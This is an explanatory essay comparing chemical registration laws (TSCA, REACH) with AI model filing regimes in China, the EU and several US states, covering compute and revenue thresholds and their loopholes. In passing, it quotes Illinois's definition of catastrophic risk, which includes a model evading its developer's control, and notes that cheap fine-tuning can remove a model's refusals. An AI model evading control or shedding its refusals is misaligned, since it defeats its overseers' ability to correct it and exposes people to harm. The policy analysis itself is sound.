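# Registering AI models and registering chemicals: how the duties compare

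## What chemical registration and AI model filing are

Chemical registration is the legal duty of companies that make or import a chemical substance to enter it in an official register, usually with information on what it is, how much of it they handle and what harm it can do. The United States passed its general law on industrial chemicals in 1976. The European Union's present system, which dates from 2007, covers most substances that a company makes or imports in amounts of a tonne or more a year. China issued the first national filing duty for artificial intelligence in December 2021, and the European Union and several US states have since required developers of AI models to notify, file with or report to a public authority.

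Before lawmakers acted in either field, companies were selling products whose dangers the authorities could not judge, and the companies held most of the information. A register is a fairly cheap way to start closing that information gap. How far it does so depends on its rules, such as whether a company must send safety data or only its address, and whether it may sell its product before anyone has read the file.

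### Registration, notification and licensing

Registration here means a duty to enter a product or its maker in an official register, with or without safety data. The simplest example is the register of companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so a regulator or a plaintiff knows whom to sue. Notification is a duty to tell an authority that a product exists or that a company plans to make one. The authority may then review the product or do nothing.

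Licensing, which EU chemical law calls authorisation, forbids an activity until an authority has approved it on the merits, and so determines who may carry it out at all. McKernon and colleagues distinguish it from mandatory standards, which set rules for how companies carry out an activity and which an authority can enforce after the product is on sale.

You can't reliably tell from a statute's name which of these it contains. In the EU, a company must register a chemical before selling it, but registration doesn't require an official to find the chemical safe. China's procedure for AI services is called "filing" in English, but the authority can in practice refuse or delay a filing.

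A second pair of terms, hazard and risk, comes from toxicology. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) defines a hazard as a substance's innate capacity to cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood of harm through exposure to it. A strong acid is equally hazardous in a sealed industrial pipe and in a bottle under a kitchen sink, but the risk is much lower in the pipe. Regulators assess risk in four steps. They identify what harm the substance can do, work out how the harm grows with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people or wildlife will be exposed to, and combine these findings to judge how often and how badly harm will occur.

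A manufacturer can test a chemical for hazard in a laboratory, but exposure depends on how the manufacturer's customers, and their customers, use it. A register that collects information only from manufacturers therefore tends to contain more about hazard than about risk.

The distinction carries over to AI imperfectly. What a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, takes the place of hazard, and who can access it, under what safeguards, takes the place of exposure. But exposure to a chemical mostly follows from making, selling and using it, while an AI model might do damage before its developer has released it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers this possibility by defining "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death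 or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control.

### From TSCA to REACH

The American law came first, and the dispute over it was about testing. In December 1970, staff of the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to show that a new chemical met health and environmental test standards before bringing it to market. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces the six years of bargaining over this requirement. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce removed it before the bill reached Congress. The Senate restored it in 1972, but the House passed a version without it, and the bill failed because the two chambers did not reconcile their versions. In 1975, news broke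 that the pesticide Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at a factory in Virginia. Industry representatives then worked out the details with Congress, and President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on 11 October 1976.

The result was a notification law with no general duty to test. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice at least 90 days before manufacture, with whatever safety data it already had. If the EPA took no action, the company could begin production, and the chemical joined an official inventory.

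The roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market went onto the inventory without any toxicity data. EPA could require tests on them only by issuing a formal rule, and for that it generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. Creager counts about 200 existing chemicals, or a third of one percent of the original 60,000, for which EPA required tests between 1976 and 2009.

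The law also gave companies a reason not to test new chemicals, because they had to submit the results, and a bad result could lead to restrictions or demands for more tests. A bacterial test for mutations cost $1,000 to $2,000 in the early 1980s and was already well known in the industry, yet a congressional analyst told the Senate in 1983 that only 17 percent of notices reported any data on mutations. Congress amended TSCA in June 2016 to obtain more toxicity data and to require EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts.

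EU law created a similar problem in a different way. It classed any substance that came to market after September 1981 as "new" and required its maker to test it before selling more than 10 kilograms. Older substances were classed as "existing". The European Commission reported 100,106 existing substances and some 2,700 new ones in its *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001). Existing substances made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market, so the strict rules applied to almost none of what people were exposed to.

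A regulation of 1993 was supposed to deal with the old stock. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Historical Legislation* (2012) sets out how it worked:

1. Companies sent in the data they already had, with fuller information for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year.
2. The Commission used these data to draw up lists of priority substances and assigned each substance to a member state.
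3. Makers of a listed substance had six months to send that state everything relevant, and twelve months to run any basic tests that nobody had yet done.
4. The national authority assessed the risk. If it wanted further tests, a committee of member states had to agree.
5. If the assessment pointed to a ban or restriction, the Commission had to propose it under a different law.

Four lists published between 1994 and 2000 contained 141 substances, about one in every 700 existing substances. By 2004, the Commission had published conclusions on 28 of them, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy.

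The European Commission concluded that authorities could demand further tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, which they could hardly ever do without test results. It also objected that public officials were assessing products for the companies that profited from them. Two legal systems with different histories had thus produced the same circular problem, and both required the state to act first on products already on sale.

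The EU adopted REACH, the regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, in December 2006, and it took effect on 1 June 2007. It replaced 40 earlier pieces of legislation, according to the journal article *REACH*. It puts old and new substances under one procedure and makes companies gather the data and assess the risks. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company may not make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it.

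Stoykova describes the four parts of REACH. A company registers a substance by sending the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier, which must contain more data at higher tonnages. ECHA and the member states check some dossiers and some substances. Substances of very high concern need an authorisation, which is true licensing. Restrictions ban or limit particular uses. Companies registered existing substances in stages up to 2018, six years later than the Commission had planned in 2001. REACH moved the work of producing and interpreting data to companies, but a public authority still has to act before a dangerous substance leaves the market.

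### The AI regimes

China's rules date from December 2021, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and three other agencies told companies to file their algorithms for review. The rules first applied to recommender systems, which choose what users see. The duty covers services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten days of launch, a provider must report its name, its field of application and a self-assessment, according to McKernon and colleagues. Rules on generative AI followed in July 2023. Public chatbots and their underlying models must pass a review, which MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, calls "a de-facto licensing regime" in its timeline *Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2023 the regulator cleared Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models.

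The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two separate duties. Providers of high-risk systems, which the Act defines by use (such as education, law enforcement and migration), must register in an EU database. McKernon and colleagues regard that database as mainly a contact directory, with the real safety requirements elsewhere in the Act. Developers of general-purpose models must notify the European Commission under Article 52 when a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". The test is chiefly a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

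AI developers in the US had a federal reporting duty for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called on them to notify the government of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If such a model also had dual-use capabilities, meaning civilian abilities that an attacker could also use, the developer was to report on three things: its current and planned training work and how it protected that work against sophisticated threats; who owned the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and how they secured them; and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. According to McKernon and colleagues, no existing model crossed the threshold at the time of publication. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. TSCA and REACH are legislation, so no single official can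 revoke them in this way.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, became the template for other states. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. SB 53 is a disclosure law and does not require developers to register before they operate.

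Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its text lacked specificity. Amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the amended Act's registration duty, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

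Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to file a similar disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and renew it every year. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois duties are a few weeks from taking effect, so nobody yet knows how either state will handle what it receives.

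| Regime | Who files | What triggers the duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Providers of algorithm-based services | Ability to shape public opinion or mobilise people | March 2022 |
| China, generative AI | Providers of generative AI services | Offering such a service to the public | August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Use in a listed field | Act in force August 2024, duties in stages |
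| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | "Systemic risk", chiefly by training compute | August 2025 |
| US executive order | Model developers | Training compute above 10^26 operations | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, by publishing and reporting | A new frontier model, or a serious incident | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | 1 January 2027 |
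| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |

### Who has compared the two fields

Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, asked how REACH, more or less as it stands, would work for machine learning. Companies with products in well-defined areas, such as facial recognition or autonomous vehicles, would register their systems with standard documentation and test them by agreed protocols. They would also pool data and share the costs, an idea Dodds took from the chemical rules on animal testing, under which companies that register the same substance share study results and pay each other for them. After some years, others could perhaps reuse the trained models, much as generic manufacturers can copy a medicine.

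Dodds offered this as a thought experiment and found many parallels, but also listed problems. Some uses of AI may deserve a ban instead of a procedure. Pooling could encourage companies to collect data that society would prefer they did not have. And there may be few uses of AI in which different firms need similar data. This last concern has become more serious since 2020. Two chemical companies can sell the same molecule and rely on one study, but two developers do not independently arrive at the same general-purpose model. Such a model also has no single area of use to write the protocol for.

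McKernon and colleagues cite chemical registration as a precedent, along with the US registers of medical devices, radioactive sources and dangerous pathogens. They conclude that registers are an ordinary tool that governments apply to most risky industries, and that frontier AI is an exception. They would not add licensing for now, because they think it suits mature industries, where people understand which precautions work, and the testing of AI models has not reached that stage.

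The argument for having a register seems sound, but the chemical precedent raises a narrower concern. The proposed register would mostly collect information that developers already have. TSCA required the same of chemical companies, and they responded by having less information to report.

A different kind of comparison starts from agencies. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched all US federal agencies for case studies that might help the designers of an AI regulator. They scored agencies on five measures:

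- how many words of restriction an agency's rules contain
- what share of its staff hold a doctorate
- how heavily it has fined the largest listed companies since 2000
- how often its rules mention risk assessment
- how often they mention the assessment of uncertainty

EPA ranked first, at or above the 95th percentile on every measure. On a scale from 0 to 1 that preserves the size of the gaps between scores, EPA scored 1, the Federal Reserve was second at 0.54, and the average was 0.03.

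The ranking is limited evidence about chemical registration. Anderson-Samways and colleagues caution that they are proposing cases for study, not endorsing them, and that their scores are not a definitive ranking. The scores also cover EPA as a whole, which administers many statutes, and the rule they identify as its highest-scoring one concerns hazardous air pollutants. EPA leads in restrictive wording and doctorates, yet under TSCA, one of the main laws it administers, it issued test rules for only 200 chemicals in three decades.

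Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, focuses more on who does the measuring than on registers. She opens with PFAS, the long-lived synthetic chemicals in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs that low doses enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. Public science took decades to catch up. Bogen expects some harms of AI to build up the same way, in low doses and unnoticed. Her example is a hiring system that always ranks certain candidates a little lower, which does as much damage as rejecting them outright but is much harder to notice.

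Bogen draws her main lesson from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book. American agencies had been reaching very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about the effects of low doses. The Red Book recommended that they keep risk assessment (what is the harm, and how sure are we?) separate from risk management (what should we do about it?). Bogen sees the two being mixed in AI, where a developer declares a model fit for release and outsiders cannot tell how much the choice of test determined that conclusion in advance.

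This is hard to reconcile with REACH, which makes the company that wants to sell a chemical responsible for assessing it. It also suggests a limit to registration in general. A duty to submit known data would have caught DuPont only if DuPont had obeyed it. TSCA has contained such a duty since 1976, but Creager cites the legal scholar Lyndon, who found it hard to enforce and often ignored.

Bogen acknowledges the weak points of the analogy. She says that limits on systems that produce text and images raise questions of free expression, which industrial chemicals do not. She also says that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying, and that a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. The contrast in numbers is doubtful for frontier models, since European officials faced 100,106 existing substances and only a handful of companies can train a model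 at the frontier. The point about small changes is harder to answer. Benzene has the same properties it had in 1981, so an old study of it is still useful, but a developer can retrain a model the week after filing its papers.

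## What triggers a duty to register

A register's filings are supposed to help show which products are dangerous, so the duty to file can't depend on knowing that already. It needs a trigger that a company can check early and at little expense. REACH uses the chemical's weight. AI laws use the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, the system's purpose or, in China, its ability to influence public opinion. These are all proxies for danger, but they reflect different parts of it. Weight roughly indicates exposure, while training compute is closer to a measure of hazard.

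### Tonnage

Under REACH, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne or more of it in a year. Each legal entity counts its tonnage of each substance separately. Further thresholds at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes divide registrants into four bands, and those in higher bands must submit more data. A company that makes a substance must register it even if it uses all of it in its own factory, though the requirements are lighter if the substance is an intermediate, a chemical consumed in making another one.

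Weight is a practical trigger because companies already record it and inspectors can check it against invoices and customs records. It is also somewhat related to exposure, since more tonnes generally mean more workers handling the chemical, more products containing it and more of it in rivers. Exposure is much harder to measure directly because it depends on what customers do with the chemical.

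Tonnage is only loosely related to exposure, though. A plant can make 5,000 tonnes of an intermediate in sealed pipes and expose almost nobody, while 800 kilograms of a fragrance ingredient can end up on the skin of millions of people. Tonnage also doesn't account for potency. It measures the amount per year, which suits substances that break down, but for persistent chemicals such as PFAS, the accumulated amount matters. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year for thirty years can leave up to 27 tonnes in the environment without ever reaching the threshold. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so ten importers can bring in 900 kilograms each, nine tonnes in total, without any of them having to register.

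REACH loosened the rule for new substances. The older EU law had required testing above 10 kilograms, and REACH raised the trigger to one tonne in exchange for also covering substances already on the market.

REACH partly corrects for its reliance on tonnage. Its first deadline for registering existing substances, in 2010, covered those known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm from one tonne upwards, as well as everything above 1,000 tonnes. Its authorisation and restriction rules have no general minimum tonnage. But these measures help only when somebody already knows about the hazard, which registration was meant to uncover.

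In the United States, a company must notify EPA before making any new substance, meaning one that is not on the TSCA inventory. The rule applies at any volume, although a company can apply for an exemption if it plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. It is easy to check whether a substance is on the inventory, but whether it is new has little to do with how dangerous it is. For example, 60,000 chemicals went straight onto the inventory without being tested.

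### What REACH leaves out

REACH exempts waste, radioactive substances, and substances used in food and medicines, which other laws cover. It also exempts a list of substances that legislators thought harmless enough, such as water, sucrose and nitrogen. Companies doing research on a new product or process can get a five-year exemption by notifying ECHA.

By far the largest exemption is for polymers, the long chains of repeating units that make up plastics, rubbers and silicones. A company can sell a million tonnes of a plastic a year without registering it. Legislators exempted polymers because there were a great many of them, most seemed to pose little risk since large molecules do not pass easily into cells, and nobody had a cheap and scientifically sound way to identify the exceptions. REACH required the Commission to revisit polymers once it had found such a method, but the exemption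 still stands nearly two decades after REACH took effect.

In the meantime, REACH makes companies register the building blocks of polymers, called monomers. An importer of PVC, for example, must register vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, rather than the PVC itself. This duty applies if the bound vinyl chloride makes up at least 2 percent of the polymer's weight and totals a tonne or more a year, unless a supplier further up the chain has already registered it. Vinyl chloride causes cancer in humans, so the rule covers a serious hazard, but it provides very little information about the plastic itself or the fragments it sheds as it ages.

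Legislators face a similar choice with AI: they can regulate general-purpose models or the finished products built from them, because a few developers train the large models and thousands of other firms adapt them. So far, legislators have mostly chosen to regulate the models.

The EU's exemption for open-source models rests on a different argument, that openness already provides transparency. Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence are exempt from most documentation duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that an open release may not reveal much about the training data, so developers must still meet the duties on copyright and on summarising that data. The exemption does not cover models that present systemic risk. REACH's exemption for polymers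 has no such cut-off, however many tonnes a company sells.

### What training compute measures

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but set out how it will enforce the Act, give a lower threshold of 10^23 for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

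The guidelines give two ways to work out the number. A developer can count hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. The developer can instead estimate C from the model. For common types of language model, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22, just under the lower line.

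An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 20,000 chips. A developer has to reserve that many chips beforehand, so nobody does a run of this size by accident. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. Estimates may be off by 30 percent, so a developer who calculates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could be at 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold.

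Compute is attractive as a trigger for much the same reasons as tonnage. It is a single number that the company has, and it is somewhat related to what the regulator cares about, because models with more parameters and more data can generally do more. As with tonnage, the relation is loose, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even though it used ten times the compute of the lower threshold.

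Tonnage rises with sales, so a chemical that becomes popular moves up a band, but a model's training compute doesn't change with its number of users. The AI Act comes closest to a tonnage measure in an annex of criteria, including the number of users, by which the Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risk even below the threshold. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

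### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will catch too few models if the concern is a fixed level of danger. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous skill halves every year. A model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations to acquire it in 2025 would need 10^25 in 2027 and half of that in 2028, when the EU's presumption would no longer cover it even though it had the same skill. Chips are also getting cheaper and training runs bigger, so more and more models that are far from the most advanced exceed the threshold. It will therefore catch too many models if the concern is only the most advanced ones.

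The AI Act mostly takes the first view. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission reads this as a moving standard. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, partly to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as under review.

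A second difficulty is that developers now use a lot of compute after pretraining, the first long run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Some of this compute goes to further training, which the laws count. The definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible.

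Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or a thousand copies that work on it together, can succeed where a single quick answer fails, even though its training compute is the same. A comparable chemical would become more toxic the longer the customer stirred it.

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, creates a bigger loophole because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large "parent". Suppose the parent has 200 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating two trillion tokens with it takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on that text takes another 2.4 × 10^23. The student's official total is about 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, although most of its abilities came from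 a model well above the threshold.

New York's original 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments removed this clause when they brought the definition of a frontier model into line with California's.

The EU has a partial remedy, which is to allow exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Developers cannot get an exemption by citing their safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with good safeguards as a risky model whose risks are being managed. In toxicology terms, this is a test of hazard, and exposure is considered later. New York defines a frontier model by a number alone and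 allows neither kind of exception.

### Revenue and public opinion

California and New York also classify frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a company can't avoid the classification by moving its models into a small subsidiary. REACH doesn't combine affiliates' tonnages, so two subsidiaries of one group that each import 800 kilograms of a substance both stay below its registration threshold.

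Revenue measures a company's ability to bear the duty, and perhaps its reach, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, particularly in an industry where investors put billions into firms with almost no sales. New York's original text would have covered such firms because it defined large developers by their spending, with a threshold of $100 million in total compute costs. The amendments replaced this with the revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as narrowing the group that faces the additional duties. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $20 million in sales can now train a model using 10^27 operations without filing a disclosure statement in New York.

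China requires a provider to file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", and sets no numerical threshold. Under rules from 2018, the phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to act together. Measures on generative AI apply the same criterion to chatbots and image generators, but exclude developers who do not offer their service to the public in mainland China.

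This trigger comes closest to exposure of all the AI triggers, because it depends on who will see the output. It is also vague, and officials decide how far it reaches. It suits a government that worries about what people read and say. It would miss a model that helps a few specialists design a pathogen if the public has no access to that model.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has $300 million in yearly revenue and no affiliates. It trains model A with 5 × 10^25 operations and model B with 2 × 10^26, and offers both in the EU, California and New York. In this example, New York's law already applies.

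| Law | Model A (5 × 10^25) | Model B (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; full systemic-risk duties | The same |
| California SB 53 | No duty; not a frontier model | Short transparency report; report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | No duty; not a frontier model | Short transparency report; report serious incidents; no disclosure statement |
| China | Filing only if the firm offers the public a service that can influence opinion | The same |

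Both models exceed the EU's compute threshold, and revenue does not matter. The firm could argue that A falls short of the most advanced models, and A's compute, which is only five times the threshold, might support that argument. The firm would have to comply while the Commission considered it.

The laws in the two American states do not cover A. B makes the firm a frontier developer, though not a large one. The firm must publish a report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It need not publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. It also faces little risk of penalties, because the civil penalties in New York's text apply to large frontier developers.

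Small changes to the facts can change which duties apply. If a parent company with $250 million in revenue buys the firm, their combined revenue is $550 million, and every duty on large developers can apply. If the firm trains A with another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and A becomes a frontier model too.

Keeping a model in-house would not necessarily avoid these duties. New York's law covers models that a company develops or operates in the state, whether or not it releases them. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, but the Commission treats a model that a company uses internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. REACH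 is simpler, since making a tonne of a substance is enough to trigger the duty.

### When two substances are the same

A threshold per substance, or per model, presupposes that someone can tell one from another. Chemists have a head start here, but even they need conventions. REACH treats a substance as including the impurities left over from manufacture and any additive that keeps it stable, but not a solvent that a company could remove without changing it. ECHA's guidance then sorts substances by composition:

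- If one constituent makes up at least 80 percent of the weight, the substance takes its name. Ethyl acetate at 99 percent purity and at 92 percent are the same substance.
- If several constituents each make up between 10 and 80 percent, the substance is a defined mixture of them, such as a blend of the three forms of xylene.
- If the composition is unknown or varies too much, as in lavender oil or a petroleum distillate, the guidance identifies the substance mainly by its source and the process that produced it. A change in either will usually make it a different substance.

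These rules serve an administrative purpose, because companies with the same substance must register it jointly and share data. They may not reflect differences in hazard. A petroleum product can count as a carcinogen because it contains 0.1 percent benzene, but an impurity that small would not change the name of a substance that is 95 percent something else.

Nanoparticles of a metal can behave quite differently from a larger piece of it, but EPA has held since 2008 that a nanoscale version of a chemical is not new if it has the same molecular identity as one on the inventory, so it needs no new-chemical notice. The EU keeps such forms within one registration but has required companies to describe them separately since 2020.

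### When two models are the same

A computer can check in moments whether two files of model weights are identical. This test is more exact than any in chemistry, but it is almost useless for a register because changing one weight in a trillion produces a different file that behaves the same. As with a petroleum distillate, the practical way to identify a model is by what went into it and how the developer made it, because nobody can infer what it will do by reading its weights.

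The Commission takes roughly this approach. Under its guidelines, a model begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. If a company sells five successive versions under five names, all built from one pretraining run, they count as one model, and the company has one file to keep up to date. The rule avoids a large number of separate filings. However, knowing which model is registered reveals little about its current behaviour, which a year of reinforcement learning may have changed a great deal.

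The Commission treats a firm that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification must use more than 10^25. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a proportion over a fixed amount because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

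The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third compute threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking. A more serious problem is that compute is a bad measure of how much a modification matters. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests can use a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The Commission could still treat a firm that does this as a provider, because the one-third rule is only an indicator. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a firm that reads the indicator will conclude that it has nothing to file. The rule also misses successive changes. If three firms in a row each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they received, the final model has had more than twice the original training compute, but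 none of the firms has reached the threshold.

Developers can merge two compatible models by averaging their weights. Under the guidelines, the merged model's compute is the total used to train all the models that went into it. Two models at 6 × 10^24 therefore make a merged model at 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk line, although neither original model was. It is unclear how this fits with the one-third rule. If a hobbyist merges two public models on a home computer, the merging itself takes almost no compute, which suggests that the hobbyist does not become a new provider. But if the second model's training counts as part of the modification, the modification used as much compute as the original model, and the hobbyist must notify the Commission.

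New York leaves more to the developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a large developer's safety framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. An outsider who fine-tunes a large public model is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power the person has used or intends to use. This is probably so even though the compute total for a frontier model includes the original training run.

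For chemicals, the regulator publishes the convention, and rival companies check each other's claims because they have to share a registration. When an AI developer decides whether an update to its own model is substantial, no rival has a reason to object.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

The duty to register in the EU's database for high-risk systems depends on a system's intended use, not on compute. But a system in a listed field, such as hiring, is exempt from the high-risk rules if the provider itself concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task like putting applications into a standard format. Under the original Act, the provider still had to register the exempt system in the database so that authorities could see who had claimed the exemption.

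In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting that duty as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and Council both restored it, according to the law-firm briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duty, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to submit a summary of their grounds for considering the system not high-risk or a list of the member states where it is available. They must still write up their assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The rules that classify these uses as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027.

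The entry will therefore show which exemption a provider relied on, but not the reasons. An official who wants the reasons has to select the system and ask for them. This is weaker than the original design, but it gives officials more than the tonnage and American compute thresholds do, because a company that makes 900 kilograms of a chemical, or trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, falls below them and leaves no entry.

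## What a company must supply

A company that crosses a threshold must prepare a file, and the files differ even more than the thresholds do. The REACH dossier for a chemical sold in thousands of tonnes can summarise dozens of laboratory studies, while a large AI developer could fit its New York disclosure statement on a page or two.

### The REACH dossier

According to ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021), every registrant sends a technical dossier, and a registrant that makes or imports 10 tonnes or more a year adds a chemical safety report.

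The technical dossier begins with the registrant's own details and the substance's name, formula and composition, including impurities. The registrant then describes how it makes the substance and what its customers use it for. The dossier also gives the hazard classification and label, guidance on safe use, and summaries of studies on the substance's properties. ECHA normally receives these summaries rather than the laboratory reports, but the summary of a key study must be detailed enough for an expert to judge the study without reading the full report.

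In a joint registration, a lead registrant submits the study summaries, while each company reports the composition and uses of its own product. No two factories make exactly the same product, so the lead registrant also states a "boundary composition", the range of compositions that the tests cover. Each company checks that its product falls within that range.

Each tonnage band adds tests to those of the bands below it:

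- From 1 tonne a year (Annex VII): physical properties such as melting point, flash point and solubility in water; tests for skin and eye damage and for skin allergy; a bacterial test for mutations; a test of acute poisoning by mouth; short tests on water fleas and algae; and a test of whether microbes break the substance down.
- From 10 tonnes (Annex VIII): mutation tests on mammalian cells, a 28-day study of repeated doses, a screening test for effects on reproduction, and a short test on fish.
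- From 100 tonnes (Annex IX): a 90-day study of repeated doses, a study of harm to the fetus, long-term tests on fish and water fleas, and tests of how far the substance builds up in living things.
- From 1,000 tonnes (Annex X): a fetal study in a second species, a study that follows exposed animals and their offspring, and more long-term tests on soil and sediment organisms.

From one tonne, REACH requires the cheap kind of mutation test that American companies mostly left out of their notices in the early 1980s. The exception is for substances that were on the market before REACH. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, their registrants generally have to supply only the physical and chemical data, unless computer predictions or the way people use the substance suggest a serious hazard. Even above 1,000 tonnes, a long-term cancer study isn't automatic, but ECHA can demand one if people have wide or frequent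 exposure and earlier results suggest a cancer risk.

A registrant that lacks adequate data for a test in Annex IX or X must propose the study to ECHA and wait for a decision before running it. Legislators added this step to prevent needless animal tests. A dossier for 500 tonnes can therefore contain a plan for a 90-day study rather than its results.

### From hazard to risk at 10 tonnes

In the chemical safety report, the company compares a chemical's hazard with people's exposure to it. The company works out a dose below which it expects no harm to people, estimates the dose they will receive from each use, and divides the estimated dose by that threshold. If the ratio is below 1, the company may describe the use as adequately controlled.

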